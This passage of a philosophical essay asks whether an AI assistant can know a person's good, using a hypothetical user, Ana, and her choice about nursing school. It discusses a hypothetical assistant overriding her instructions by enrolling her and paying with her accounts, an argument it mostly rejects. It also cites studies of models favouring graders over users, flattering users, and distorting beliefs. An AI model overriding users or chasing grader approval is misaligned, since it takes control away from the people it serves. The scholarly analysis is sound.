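Carroll and colleagues illustrate the third row with Derek, a character adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. An AI that followed his original scores would encourage him to write, and would keep encouraging him even after he came to hate it. The seventh row includes Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

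The model assumes that the AI knows how every version of a person would score every action, and how each action would change her. The problem arises even with this knowledge, so better predictions would not solve it. The scores alone also cannot establish whether an influence is bad, so someone has to judge which changes are legitimate. If the AI were teaching Bob something he found tedious at first and later loved, the scores could be the same, and most people would approve.

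These examples show that each approach can fail, but they don't show how often. The versions of a person will also agree about many things. Every version of Ana would presumably want to know the last date for withdrawing, so the assistant can tell her without deciding which version to serve. Carroll and colleagues note that people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat changing selves.

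### Whether the person would endorse it later

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will change people's preferences and proposes limits on how they do so. One limit is a test of later endorsement. After a chosen period, the person looks back and considers whether she would have preferred a readily available alternative. The system fails if her dissatisfaction exceeds a set level. If Ana's assistant withdrew her application and two years later she wished it had asked the school to hold her place, her regret would count against the assistant.

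By itself, this test has the same weakness as maximising the person's scores at the end. Bob's case would pass it, because once he is a conspiracy theorist he is glad that the AI showed him the theories. *Constructive Alignment* therefore also limits how far a system may move someone's preferences away from where they would otherwise have been. Suppose Ana's wish to study, on a scale from 0 to 1, would have stayed at 0.3 without the assistant, but over three months of conversations it goes to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The monthly differences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 add up to 0.5. If the limits were 0.25 in any month and 0.6 in total, the assistant would be within both. But a lasting change counts towards the total every month, whether or not Ana is pleased with it, so if her wish stayed at 0.5 for a fourth month, the total would reach 0.7 and exceed the limit even if the assistant had said nothing more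 about studying.

The comparison also treats Ana's life without the assistant as neutral, although her brother's remark is part of that life. If the assistant only undid the remark's effect, the test would still count this as influence. The paper concedes that such a baseline is unsuitable where existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction, and it allows other baselines, such as the effect a human tutor would have.

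Two of its other conditions may be more useful to Ana. A system should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, which would rule out converting Bob if the conspiracy theories are false. And when it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep that person's options open. For Ana, this would favour asking the school whether she could start a year later, rather than giving up her place. The paper leaves open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits, and says those choices are partly moral.

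### Ratings from real conversations

Companies often train AI systems on users' ratings, so it matters whether people give high ratings to conversations that weaken their control over their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in December 2025. They used an AI classifier to look for conversations in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over decisions that depended on their values. For conversations that people had also labelled, the classifier's rating was within one step of theirs on a four-step scale more than 95 per cent of the time.

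Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of some kind appeared in less than 1 per cent of conversations about software but in about 8 per cent of those about relationships and lifestyle, where some users asked what to say to a partner or relative and sent Claude's words unchanged.

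In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received positive ratings more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. Although its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave the riskier answer a higher score. A company that trained an assistant to win approval could therefore make such conversations more common without intending to.

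High ratings do not prove that these users were worse off. The study mostly measured risk, because a single conversation seldom shows what someone's values are, and Sharma and colleagues note that some people may simply want to hand decisions over. Stronger evidence comes from the few users who came back and described what had happened. Some had sent messages Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had acted on false beliefs Claude confirmed still held those beliefs and expressed no regret, so at that point they would have passed a test of later endorsement, as Bob would.

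### Values and roles instead of preferences

Some researchers, including Keyun Ruan, conclude that AI systems should not aim at preferences at all. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) observes that an AI can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. Ruan would instead judge a system by how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, so it would get no credit merely for giving Ana a craving and satisfying it. But someone has to decide what flourishing includes, so the theory is open to the objections that Terlazzo raised against Nussbaum's list.

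In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose "thick models of value". According to *Constructive Alignment*, these would represent norms, roles and obligations as well as preferences, and would apply to institutions as well as AI systems. A thick model of Ana might record that she feels bound to look after her father, that she enjoys working out how medicines act, and that she thinks her brother should do his share. This would help an adviser much more than knowing that she has a 12 per cent chance of applying. For instance, it would show that her brother's help might let her keep both things she cares about. But *Constructive Alignment* objects that the proposal describes what a coherent system would look like without saying how to train one. An AI would also have to learn Ana's values from what she says and does, so it would still need assumptions about which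 of her words and actions reflect them.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* treats preferences as evidence of people's values and reasons. It proposes that an AI should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. They might agree, for example, that an assistant should never secretly try to change what a user wants. They might also expect it to check before withdrawing an application that had taken months to prepare, as a good secretary would. To follow this rule, neither the secretary nor the assistant would need to know whether Ana would be better off as a nurse.

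## When a person should believe an AI about their own good

Suppose Ana's assistant checks with her before withdrawing the application, and tells her that she would be better off going to nursing school. She can ignore it, but she still has to decide whether to believe it. The best-known reason for her to trust her own judgement comes from Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that each adult is "the person most interested in his own well-being", and that even the most ordinary man or woman knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions about what is good for people like Ana, which may be false, or true of most of them but not of her.

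Mill argued that other people usually know less about a person's life than she does and care less about how it goes. An assistant with years of Ana's messages challenges the first claim, because it doesn't have to rely on presumptions about women of her age. It doesn't challenge the second. Mill thought that anyone without a strong personal attachment to a person had only a trifling interest in how her life goes, and the company that runs the assistant has no such attachment to Ana.

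### If the chooser no longer knows best

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, co-author of *Nudge*, has returned several times to Mill's claim about knowledge. In *Hayekian behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2021) pairs Mill with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who also defended free choice partly because of what individual choosers know. Behavioural economists have since found many ways in which choosers make mistakes. In one study Sunstein cites, car buyers counted a dollar of future fuel costs as only 16 to 39 cents.

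Sunstein suggests looking at what people choose when conditions are good. For Ana, this means asking what she would choose if she were asked in the morning as well as late in the evening, knew what the course involved, had to decide instead of letting a deadline pass, focused less on the entrance test, and thought beyond the coming month.

Under this approach, Ana's choices remain the standard, and the only question is which of them to trust. Sunstein says in *Come On, Man!* (2021) that this is not his own view and that he would not give individual choices decisive authority. *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* quotes a remark, apparently his, that a planner might have more information than the choosers, along with a warning to notice the word "might".

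In *Brave New World?* (2024), Sunstein describes Choice Engines, tools that use information about a person to recommend what she should choose. Unlike a law or a label, they can treat people differently. Calorie labels, for example, seem to have more effect on people who already control their eating than on people who struggle to, so they may make meals less enjoyable for the first group without helping the second. A Choice Engine could warn only the people a warning would help. It might offer a list of suitable options, ask "are you sure you want to?", or block every option except one. Sunstein wants people to keep a high degree of freedom because they care about different things. He also warns that an engine may lack information about someone's tastes, be biased, or serve designers who want her money or time. In the abstract of *Liberal AI* (2026), he argues that such engines could respect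 people's autonomy and dignity while correcting their ignorance and biases.

Sunstein therefore defends free choice even when the chooser doesn't know best. But if an engine has correctly identified Ana's values, she has little reason to disbelieve it just because people's values vary.

The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies with another of Mill's arguments, which does not depend on who knows more. He compared judgement to a muscle that grows only with use. If a woman accepts an engine's advice about which car to buy, she may get a better car without having weighed anything herself. After ten years of this she can still refuse any recommendation, but she has lost the skill of judging when she should. The essay also objects that an engine which steers people towards what they would choose without biases has to decide what counts as a bias. As a woman takes more of its advice, her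 wants come to match its picture of her, which feels to her like self-improvement.

The essay cites as evidence *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which school students practised mathematics with an AI. They scored 48 per cent higher than other students on the practice problems, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam without the AI. The harm largely disappeared with another version that gave hints instead of answers, so it seems to depend on how the AI helps. The worry is also more about habits than single decisions. Ana has been making judgements about her father's care for nine years, and taking advice once about her career will not ruin her ability to make them.

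If autonomy is part of a good life, Ana would also lose something if the assistant chose for her, even if it chose well. She can believe what it tells her and still make the choice herself, just as a smoker can believe her doctor about cancer and still decide whether to stop. But working out what matters to her is a large part of choosing a career. If she simply accepts the assistant's answer about which life is better for her, she skips more of that work than if she accepts its answer about how long the course takes.

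### What makes someone an authority

People often believe doctors and accountants without following their reasoning. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks when people should believe an AI in the same way. He starts from the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, under which an adviser is an epistemic authority for someone on a subject if she correctly believes that the adviser is in a much better position than she is to find out the truth about it, and is able and willing to help her do so.

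A person is an authority in this sense for someone in particular, whereas an expert has to know more than most people. Ana has no medical training, but she could be an authority on stroke care for a neighbour whose husband has just come home from hospital. The neighbour also has to be right to trust her, which rules out both a fraud whom everyone believes and a brilliant adviser whom nobody yet has reason to believe.

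Some philosophers think an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, which would probably exclude today's AI systems. Lange thinks reliability matters more, so some AI systems could qualify as authorities.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Suppose Ana has found an authority who disagrees with her. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that the authority's view should replace Ana's own reasons on the question. Zagzebski applies Joseph Raz's theory of practical authority to belief. Raz holds that people have reason to obey an authority if they will do better by obeying than by relying on their own judgement. In his example, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator's decision already takes their arguments into account, so they would defeat the purpose of going to him if they then weighed his decision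 against those arguments.

Lange calls the main argument for this view the track-record argument. To illustrate it, suppose a pharmacist answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions about medicines correctly, Ana answers 70 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 of every 100 questions, and the pharmacist will be right on 27 of those. Ana will be right on 90 of the 100 if she always defers, but on only 80 if she sticks to her own view in a randomly chosen half of the disagreements.

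On the rival total-evidence view, Ana should add the pharmacist's answer to her own evidence and give it a lot of weight. With the same numbers, she can be about 95 per cent sure of the answer when they agree, but only about 79 per cent sure that the pharmacist is right when they disagree. If she ignores her own reasons, she has to be 90 per cent sure in both cases. She may also know something that explains a disagreement, such as that her father has stopped taking another tablet. If such knowledge lets her spot five of the seven questions on which only she is right, and she defers on the rest, she will be right 95 times out of 100. Zagzebski could reply that people often think they have spotted such a case when they haven't. If Ana also overrules the pharmacist on six questions where he is right, she will do worse than if she had always deferred.

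The case for replacement looks even stronger with AI, Lange says, because some systems are more accurate than human experts in narrow fields, never get tired and improve quickly. But he thinks the usual objections also become stronger:

- An authority may not have considered something that the person knows. When a system is usually right, people tend to assume that it has already taken everything into account.
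- People can grow up trusting the wrong authorities. An AI may also select what they read, so that they never come across evidence against it, and it may lack the hesitation or inconsistency that gives away a bad human adviser.
- Someone who discards her own reasons may get nothing in their place. A doctor who accepts an unexplained diagnosis from a machine no longer has any grounds of her own for thinking it is right.

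The last objection applies less to Ana's assistant than to a machine that only labels scans, because she can ask the assistant to explain its answer. But the explanation may not describe what produced that answer.

Lange prefers a total-evidence view, on which people should defer to a proven AI system unless they have a particular reason not to. He lists four: the question lies outside the field in which the system has been shown to work, the system has a bias or keeps making the same mistakes, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, and the person knows something the system probably hasn't considered.

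Ana nearly always knows something about her own life that the assistant doesn't, so Lange's default would hardly ever apply to her. For example, her father may have told her on Sunday that he hates the idea of a stranger washing him, and she may not have mentioned it to the assistant. She could tell the assistant about the conversation and ask again, as Lange suggests, but this helps only if the new answer responds to what her father said and not to her unhappiness with the first answer.

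Lange concludes that few current systems qualify as authorities. The closest are specialised tools, such as medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical tests and that doctors can overrule.

### Helping Ana to ask

An assistant could also avoid giving verdicts. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, wants AI to help people inquire instead of nudging them towards what it thinks is best. In his example, a hurried customer on a food delivery service is about to order fish and vegetables, as he would after careful thought. A banner then shows him today's most popular dish, and he orders that instead because he worries about missing out. The service has not removed any option, but it has led him to a choice he would not endorse on reflection. Personalised nudges are also hard for the public to monitor, because if everyone sees a different banner, people cannot compare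 notes about what the service is doing to them.

Koralus's model is the good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students have faced the main questions about a subject but does not try to convert them to the tutor's own view. Koralus calls the aim erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for questioning. A person's judgement is in equilibrium if she would keep it whichever of the relevant questions she considered, even if she never considers most of them. He argues that if a question changes her mind by her own standards, the new view is hers, whoever asked the question.

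Ana's assistant might ask whether she would feel differently about studying if her brother had encouraged her, and who could be with her father on weekdays. If she still wanted to withdraw, the assistant would have helped her without saying which life was better.

An assistant can steer people with questions too. If it asked five questions about what she would miss by staying at home and none about her father, she would soon guess its opinion. Koralus accepts that a tutor's own view influences which questions come up. As safeguards, he proposes that communities of inquirers work out which questions matter, and that users control their own systems, keep their conversations private and be able to switch to a competitor. Even well-chosen questions may leave a bad judgement in place. The woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband might consider them all calmly and go on obeying him.

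Inquiry is also a slow way to learn a fact. If the assistant has good evidence that former carers usually pass the first year, it should tell Ana, as a tutor would tell a student the date of a battle. Koralus's method suits the part of her decision that depends on what matters to her.

### Whether anyone can be an expert on a person's good

If a radiologist says a lump is cancerous, a biopsy can show whether she is right. The result doesn't depend on what she or the patient hopes, and it arrives soon enough for her to learn from her mistakes. After thousands of cases, other people can tell how often she is right.

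Nothing similar would show whether nursing was better for Ana. If she goes, nobody will see the life she would have had at home. Someone could ask her in ten years whether she had chosen well, and her answer would be the main check on the assistant's advice. But nursing would have changed her by then, and the assistant might have influenced her answer by telling her for ten years that she had chosen well.

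The contrast with medicine is only partial. A surgeon may know that removing a patient's voice box would improve his chance of living another five years, but can't tell from a scan how much the patient values his voice. And some questions in Ana's decision have checkable answers, such as whether she would pass the course and what her father's care would cost. An AI could become an expert on all of these, but whether it could also be an expert on how much each should count depends on what a person's good is.

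If hedonism is right, researchers could test whether an AI is an expert on people's good by asking nurses and full-time carers several times a day how they felt, then comparing the reports with the AI's predictions. They would not need anyone's verdict on a whole life. On an informed-desire theory, the expert would be whoever best predicted Ana's informed verdict. On an objective-list theory, an expert would have to know what belongs on the list and how to rank the items. Philosophers have argued about this for centuries, and no test result has shown which of them is right.

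People trust some friends about how to live. Suppose a friend warned Ana against a flat and a boyfriend, and Ana later agreed with her about both. The friend has earned some authority, though only with Ana and only on matters of that kind. An assistant could earn authority in the same way.

### What Ana should ask of an AI adviser

Mill's claim about knowledge suggests that Ana should want to see the adviser's track record, measured by a standard it does not control. His claim about motive suggests that the adviser should have no stake in the answer. Lange's objections suggest that Ana should also be able to examine the adviser's reasons and contest its conclusions. Current AI systems meet some of these conditions better than others.

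AI systems have little track record on major life decisions. The prediction studies show that AI can forecast some of people's answers and choices, but they did not follow anyone who lived as an AI had recommended. Ana could test her own assistant on smaller matters. Before she tried an evening class or a weekend away, she and the assistant could each write down whether she would enjoy it, without her seeing the assistant's prediction. The cases where they disagreed would show which of them predicted better. If they disagreed 12 times and the assistant was right 9 times, that would be encouraging, although someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 7 per cent of the time. It would still not show that the assistant was right about nursing, which is a much bigger change than an evening class.

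Present systems fall furthest short on the condition of having no stake. Companies earn money when people keep using their assistants, and developers train models to get high scores from a grader, which may be a person or another AI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. This shows that training can lead a model to favor something other than the user's wishes, though not how often the assistants people use do so. If graders preferred answers that encourage people to study, Ana's assistant might encourage her whether or not nursing suited her.

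Graders and users also often like agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, talking to a flattering model about a personal conflict made people surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were keener to use it again. Newer models may flatter less, but a company that trains its models on users' approval still has a reason to let them flatter.

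An AI's agreement is very weak evidence if the AI tends to flatter. Suppose Ana thinks withdrawing is equally likely to be right or wrong for her. Her assistant would support withdrawing 90 per cent of the time if withdrawing were right and 80 per cent if it were wrong. Its support should make her only about 53 per cent sure that withdrawing is right. If it objected, she should be about 67 per cent sure that withdrawing is wrong, because a flatterer rarely objects without a reason. But she should also consider whether its training might have given it another reason to object, such as a grader's enthusiasm for education.

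Human advisers have stakes too. A surgeon may earn more by operating, so patients ask how she is paid and see another surgeon who will not do the operation. Ana could likewise ask a model from a different company. This is less useful than a second surgeon's opinion if both companies trained their models on similar text and rewarded them for similar things, because the models may then make the same mistake.

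Current systems do better at giving reasons that Ana can examine. The assistant can show her the message about her brother and the ones she wrote in the spring, and point her to the school's figures on how many students finish. She can check all of this without trusting the assistant or knowing how it reached its conclusion. But she can't easily see what it left out. It may have picked three messages out of thousands, so she should also ask for the strongest evidence that she would be happier at home.

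Ana can contest anything the assistant says by replying, but if it gives in whenever she objects, she learns nothing from arguing with it. She could test this by first saying only that she disagrees, and then telling it what her father said on Sunday. An adviser worth believing would keep its view after the bare objection and reconsider it after hearing what her father said. If the assistant did the opposite, she should give its opinion of her career very little weight.

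An assistant that passed would still not have shown that it can judge which life is better for her. She could reasonably believe what it says about the course once she has checked a few of its claims with the school. She should treat its view that she would be better off as a nurse as a reason to spend a day on a ward before she gives up her place.

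## Whether knowing a person's informed desires would justify overriding them

Suppose the assistant passes every test Ana can devise, and has correctly worked out that a fully informed Ana would want her to go to nursing school. She has spent a day on a ward and reread her old messages, and she still tells it to withdraw. The assistant handles her email and her accounts, so it could accept the place in her name, pay the deposit and book a carer for her father. An argument for doing this might go as follows:

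1. A fully informed Ana would want the actual Ana to go to nursing school.
2. What a fully informed Ana would want for her is what Ana really wants.
3. So Ana really wants to go to nursing school.
4. Respecting a person means giving effect to what she really wants.
5. So enrolling Ana against her instructions respects her.

The argument is attractive because it makes overriding Ana look like obeying her. The assistant would not have to claim any right to run her life, since it would only be carrying out her will. Probably no one could establish the first premise, but the argument has problems even if it is true.

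### The man on the bridge

Mill's example of the damaged bridge seems to support the argument. Grill, in *Respect for what?*, quotes Mill's view that a bystander who seizes a man about to cross does not really infringe his liberty, because "liberty consists in doing what one desires" and the man does not desire to fall into the river. Grill uses the case to distinguish choices, which show in what people do, from preferences, which are overall comparisons of the options. The man chooses to cross, but he prefers staying dry to falling in.

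However, the bystander acts on a preference the man already has. He wanted to stay out of the river before anyone seized him, and he will say so as soon as he learns about the damage. Ana has learned what the assistant knows, as far as it can tell her, and still doesn't prefer nursing, so the assistant would be acting on a preference that only an imagined version of her has.

To make the bridge case more like Ana's, suppose the man knows about the damage and wants to cross anyway because his daughter is ill on the other side. A bystander believes the man would wait if he could vividly imagine drowning. Mill would not let the bystander hold him back. When harm is possible but not certain, Mill says, only the person himself can judge whether his reason for taking the risk is good enough. Others should warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious or otherwise unable to think properly.

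### Berlin on true selves

In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin attacked reasoning like the second premise. People often speak of a higher self, which reasons and plans, and a lower self, which gives in to impulse. If the higher self is the real one, anyone who claims to know what it wants can bully the actual person in its name. Berlin thought political movements had done this on a huge scale, by identifying people's real selves with a nation, a class or the march of history. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses.

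Berlin accepted that coercing people can sometimes benefit them, but he objected to the further claim that they have unknowingly willed it and so are not being coerced. On this view, the assistant could argue that enrolling Ana would be good for her and that this matters more than her refusal, but not that she had secretly agreed. If it admits that it is acting against her will, people can still ask whether the benefit is large enough to justify doing so, whereas if it insists that it is doing what she really wants, it can dismiss all her protests as not coming from her real self.

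### What she would agree to

A defender of the argument could drop the claim about what Ana really wants and say it is enough that a fully informed Ana would consent. Surgeons operate on unconscious accident victims partly because the victims would agree if they could.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied to arguments of this kind with an example about a painting. On Monday its owner would have sold it for $100 because he did not know its value. On Tuesday he learned that it was worth much more. Nobody may make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday. Dworkin concluded that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one.

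Ana's case differs from the painting because she would consent if she knew more, whereas the owner would have consented only while knowing less. But she still isn't bound by consent she hasn't given. In the accident, hypothetical consent stands in for an answer the victim can't give, whereas Ana can answer and has said no. If a conscious, competent patient refuses an operation and her surgeon thinks she would agree if she understood the scan better, the surgeon has to explain it again rather than operate.

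Besides, a fully informed Ana might not consent. The first premise concerns only where she would want Ana to end up. Imagine that a matchmaking service could identify the man a woman would be happiest with. She might well want to marry him without wanting the service to marry her to him. Her informed desires can include a desire to decide for herself, and an informed-desire theorist has to count it like any other. The informed Ana might rank her possible futures in this order:

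1. Ana becomes a nurse because she chose to.
2. Ana stays at home because she chose to.
3. Ana becomes a nurse because the assistant enrolled her.

If so, Ana's informed self would want her to be a nurse, but enrolling her would still give her the future that self ranks last. Other people's informed selves might want outside intervention. A gambler's might rank having his account blocked above losing his house by his own choice. The best evidence for this would be a request for the block that he made on a calm day, in which case he has actually consented.

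### Experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues against rule by the wise. He calls the inference from knowing best to having authority the expert/boss fallacy, and his reply to the would-be ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietician on a train may know better than the other passengers what they should eat, but that does not entitle her to take away their food. The same objection applies to someone who thinks well-being matters more than consent and says that the assistant should act simply because it knows best.

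Estlund thinks a boss can sometimes have authority without actual consent. In one of his examples, a plane has crashed and a flight attendant orders an uninjured passenger to help with the wounded. The passenger refuses to take orders. Estlund thinks it is wrong of him to refuse, and that the attendant therefore has authority over him anyway. This gives hypothetical consent some force, but only where a person *ought* to consent. Ana does nothing wrong by refusing to let software choose her career. If she were putting her father in danger, the assistant might have grounds to act, but for his good rather than hers.

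On Raz's theory of practical authority, expertise justifies authority over people only if they will do better by obeying and if doing the right thing matters more than deciding for themselves. The second condition is probably met when a pharmacist sets a dose, but choosing a career or a husband is a standard example of a decision where it isn't.

### A better case for stepping in

Grill observes that nobody has a right to unknowingly walk into an empty lift shaft, or an interest in being free to do so. Soft paternalists argue from cases like this, and AI assistants will face many of them. If Ana told an assistant to pay her rent into an account that belonged to a fraudster, it should hold the payment until she answered its warning, because this would serve her existing purpose of paying her rent.

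Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, provides material for a bolder case by distinguishing two values within autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final word about one's life, and non-alienation is having a life that fits one's deep commitments. His example is a man who cares about his diet for the sake of his health, his family and his work, but gives in to a fancy dessert. He is sovereign, because nobody has forced him, but he is acting against his own commitments. If his son takes the dessert away, the man's life fits his commitments better, but he no longer has the final word.

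Autonomy can therefore count for overriding someone as well as against it. Enoch also stresses that autonomy comes in degrees, so a small loss of control might be worth a large gain in non-alienation. Suppose Ana still longs to be a nurse and is withdrawing only because the entrance test terrifies her. If the assistant obeys, it helps her abandon something she is deeply committed to. This is a better case for overriding her than the five-step argument, because it appeals to what she cares about now. It therefore does not apply if nine years as a carer have left her with no such commitment.

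Enoch's two values also help explain the case of the accident victim. She can't have the final word while she is unconscious, so the surgeon can only try to do what fits her commitments. Both values are at stake in Ana's case because she is awake.

An assistant could nudge Ana instead of overriding her, perhaps by bringing up nursing school only on mornings when she had slept well. She would still have the final word, and if the school suits her commitments, she would not be alienated either. Enoch thinks such nudges still don't fully respect a person's autonomy. He gives the example of a man who waits until after dinner to suggest his favourite holiday because he knows his partner gives way more easily after a good meal. The holiday may suit her very well, but a relationship conducted entirely in this way would clearly be a poor one.

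Enoch argues that a fully autonomous life fits a person's commitments *because* she directs it, and that nudging breaks this link. He compares autonomy to knowledge. A man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time, but he doesn't know the time. Similarly, Ana would sign a form that suited her, but only because the assistant had picked the right morning. People feel uneasy about being nudged even when they trust the nudger and accept that the nudger knows best, as when they are nudged towards salad and admit that they should be eating it.

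This diagnosis does not show that nudging is wrong, a question Enoch leaves open. He also points out that the time before dinner is not special. Whenever the assistant raises the subject, its timing may affect what Ana says. It can at least tell her why it chose that morning and ask her again on a bad morning.

### Respecting both choices and preferences

The fourth premise is that we owe respect to what a person really wants. Grill thinks it is a mistake to respect only one thing. If people always knew the facts, had consistent preferences and acted on them, it would make no difference whether others respected their choices or their preferences. But people often have false beliefs, prefer different things depending on the order in which they see the options, and choose what they don't prefer.

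A popular compromise is to respect a person's choice as long as nothing impairs it, and otherwise to treat her as she would want if she were informed and rational. Grill asks why unimpaired choices deserve respect. If the only reason is that they match her informed preferences, the choices have no importance of their own, and an assistant that knew Ana's informed preferences could ignore her choices even when nothing impaired them.

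Grill argues that even mistaken choices matter, because choices are how people act in the world. Someone who knocks over a vase he could not have seen is not to blame, but he should still pick up the pieces and apologize, because he broke it. Likewise, if Ana withdraws in a panic, withdrawing is still something she did. On Grill's view, others always have some reason to let a choice take effect, though other reasons may outweigh it.

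Grill thinks that preferences deserve respect too, and that "true" preferences deserve the most. He defines a person's true preferences as the informed and consistent ones among those she actually has, which is a more modest idea than Berlin's similarly named "true self". This definition excludes a wish that Ana would have only if she were fully informed.

Grill's view also largely protects adapted preferences. He treats how a person came to have a preference as a matter between her and her own character and circumstances. Others may criticise how she formed it, perhaps rightly, but they have no less reason to respect it. He separates respect for a person's will from care for her well-being. An assistant that enrolled Ana because she would flourish as a nurse might be acting out of care, but it would not be respecting her will.

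If Ana has thought it over and prefers to stay at home, her choice and her preference both favour withdrawing. They conflict if she is panicking and still prefers nursing overall. On Grill's view, the assistant then has a reason to carry out her instruction and a reason not to, and it is hard to say in general which is stronger. The assistant can partly respect both her choice and her preference by waiting until the next morning and asking again. If the deadline is midnight, the assistant has to tell her so and let her decide.

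### Informed preferences as a guide to policy

A company that writes rules for an assistant is more like a government than a friend, because the same rule will apply to millions of people. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler propose that governments and employers nudge people in ways that leave them better off "as judged by themselves". They mean the judgement people would make with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The philosopher Sarah Conly goes further and defends coercion, such as banning cigarettes, to help people achieve their own goals.

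Mozaffar Qizilbash, in *Informed desire and the ambitions of libertarian paternalism* (2012), interprets Sunstein and Thaler's standard as an informed-desire theory and worries that it brings that theory's difficulties into policy. An official cannot find out how much a saver would put into his pension if he had unlimited cognitive abilities. She can only guess, and will be tempted to rely on her own idea of a sensible life. If she guesses wrong, people lose money or freedom, whereas a philosopher's mistake about an idealized preference is a problem for the theory.

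The economist Robert Sugden doubts that there is anything to guess. With two colleagues, he argued in 2016 that behavioural economists picture each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. A diner might choose cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. On this picture, one of those choices is a mistake, and the agent inside knows which. But the diner may have made no error of reasoning either time, and being cleverer would not help him decide how much he should care about the taste of cake. Ana's rankings raise the same difficulty, because they changed with the order in which she learned about her possible lives.

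Sugden accepts that people's choices do not reveal consistent preferences, but thinks policy should respect the choices anyway. He wants people to have as many opportunities as possible to get whatever they may turn out to want, without anyone deciding which of their wants are real. An assistant built on his principles would look for ways to keep Ana's place open for another year, and would withdraw the application if she insisted. Grill agrees with part of this criticism. If preferences depend so much on context, anyone who wants to base policy on them has to explain why they deserve respect. But Sugden's approach gives Ana's message full weight even if she would have written a different one at breakfast, whereas a friend who knew that would probably wait until breakfast before acting on it.

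### When overriding would do more good

People who weigh benefits against losses can compare overriding with advising. The following figures are invented. Score Ana's life if she withdraws as 0. If she goes to nursing school and the assistant is right about her, she gains 10. If it is wrong, she loses 20, because she has given up her father's last good years for work she hates. If it enrols her against her will, she also loses 5 by losing control of the decision, whether or not it is right. Suppose the assistant has a probability of 0.8 of being right. The expected value of overriding her is

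0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 − 5 = 8 − 4 − 5 = −1

so she would do slightly better if it obeyed her. If it only advises her, and she follows its advice half the time whether the advice is good or bad, the expected value is 0.5 × (8 − 4) = 2.

| What changes | Overriding | Advising |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 2 |
| The assistant is right 95 per cent of the time | 3.5 | 4.25 |
| The assistant is always right | 5 | 5 |
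| She follows only one piece of advice in ten | −1 | 0.4 |
| Losing control costs her 1 instead of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| She gains 50 instead of 10 if it is right | 31 | 18 |
| She loses 60 instead of 20 if it is wrong | −9 | −2 |

Greater accuracy improves the results of advising as well as overriding, so it favours overriding less than one might expect. With these stakes, overriding would only do as well as advising even if the assistant were never wrong. Overriding is better when the stakes are high compared with the loss of control, or when losing control hardly matters to the person. The man on the bridge is an extreme case. Stopping him could save his life and would delay him by a minute at most if he already knew about the damage, and there is no time to advise him. In the last row, a mistake would do so much harm that the assistant should give Ana the facts without a recommendation.

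Advice also does better if Ana can tell good advice from bad. If she follows 60 per cent of the good advice and 20 per cent of the bad, its expected value is 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 20 = 4. Overriding her has the same expected value before subtracting the loss of control.

The probability of 0.8 is harder to reach than it looks. An assistant overrides Ana only when they disagree, so the relevant record is its record in disagreements. Like the pharmacist's, that record will usually be worse than its overall record.

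The figure for the harm of losing control is harder to set than any of the others. An assistant will override people often if its company sets the figure at 1, and hardly ever if the company sets it at 15. An informed-desire theorist would ask what the informed Ana would say, and would set the figure high if she strongly wants to decide for herself. Overriding Ana may also harm other people, who might stop confiding in their assistants after hearing what happened to her. Someone who thinks Ana has a right to choose her career will reject the whole method of putting a number on her control, since a right can forbid an intervention even when the expected benefit is enormous, as when a patient refuses surgery.

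### "You'll be glad I did it"

The assistant might expect Ana to thank it one day. Dana Howard's *Transforming Others: On the Limits of "You'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2015) examines this kind of justification. A decision made for someone can cause that person to approve of it later, as Bob's satisfaction with his conspiracy theories showed.

Elizabeth Harman discussed a case in which parents could restore their deaf baby's hearing. If they leave the child deaf, he will probably grow up to love his life, his language and his deaf friends, and be glad that they did nothing. If they restore his hearing, he will probably be glad of that too. The parents therefore can't choose by asking which decision he would later be glad of.

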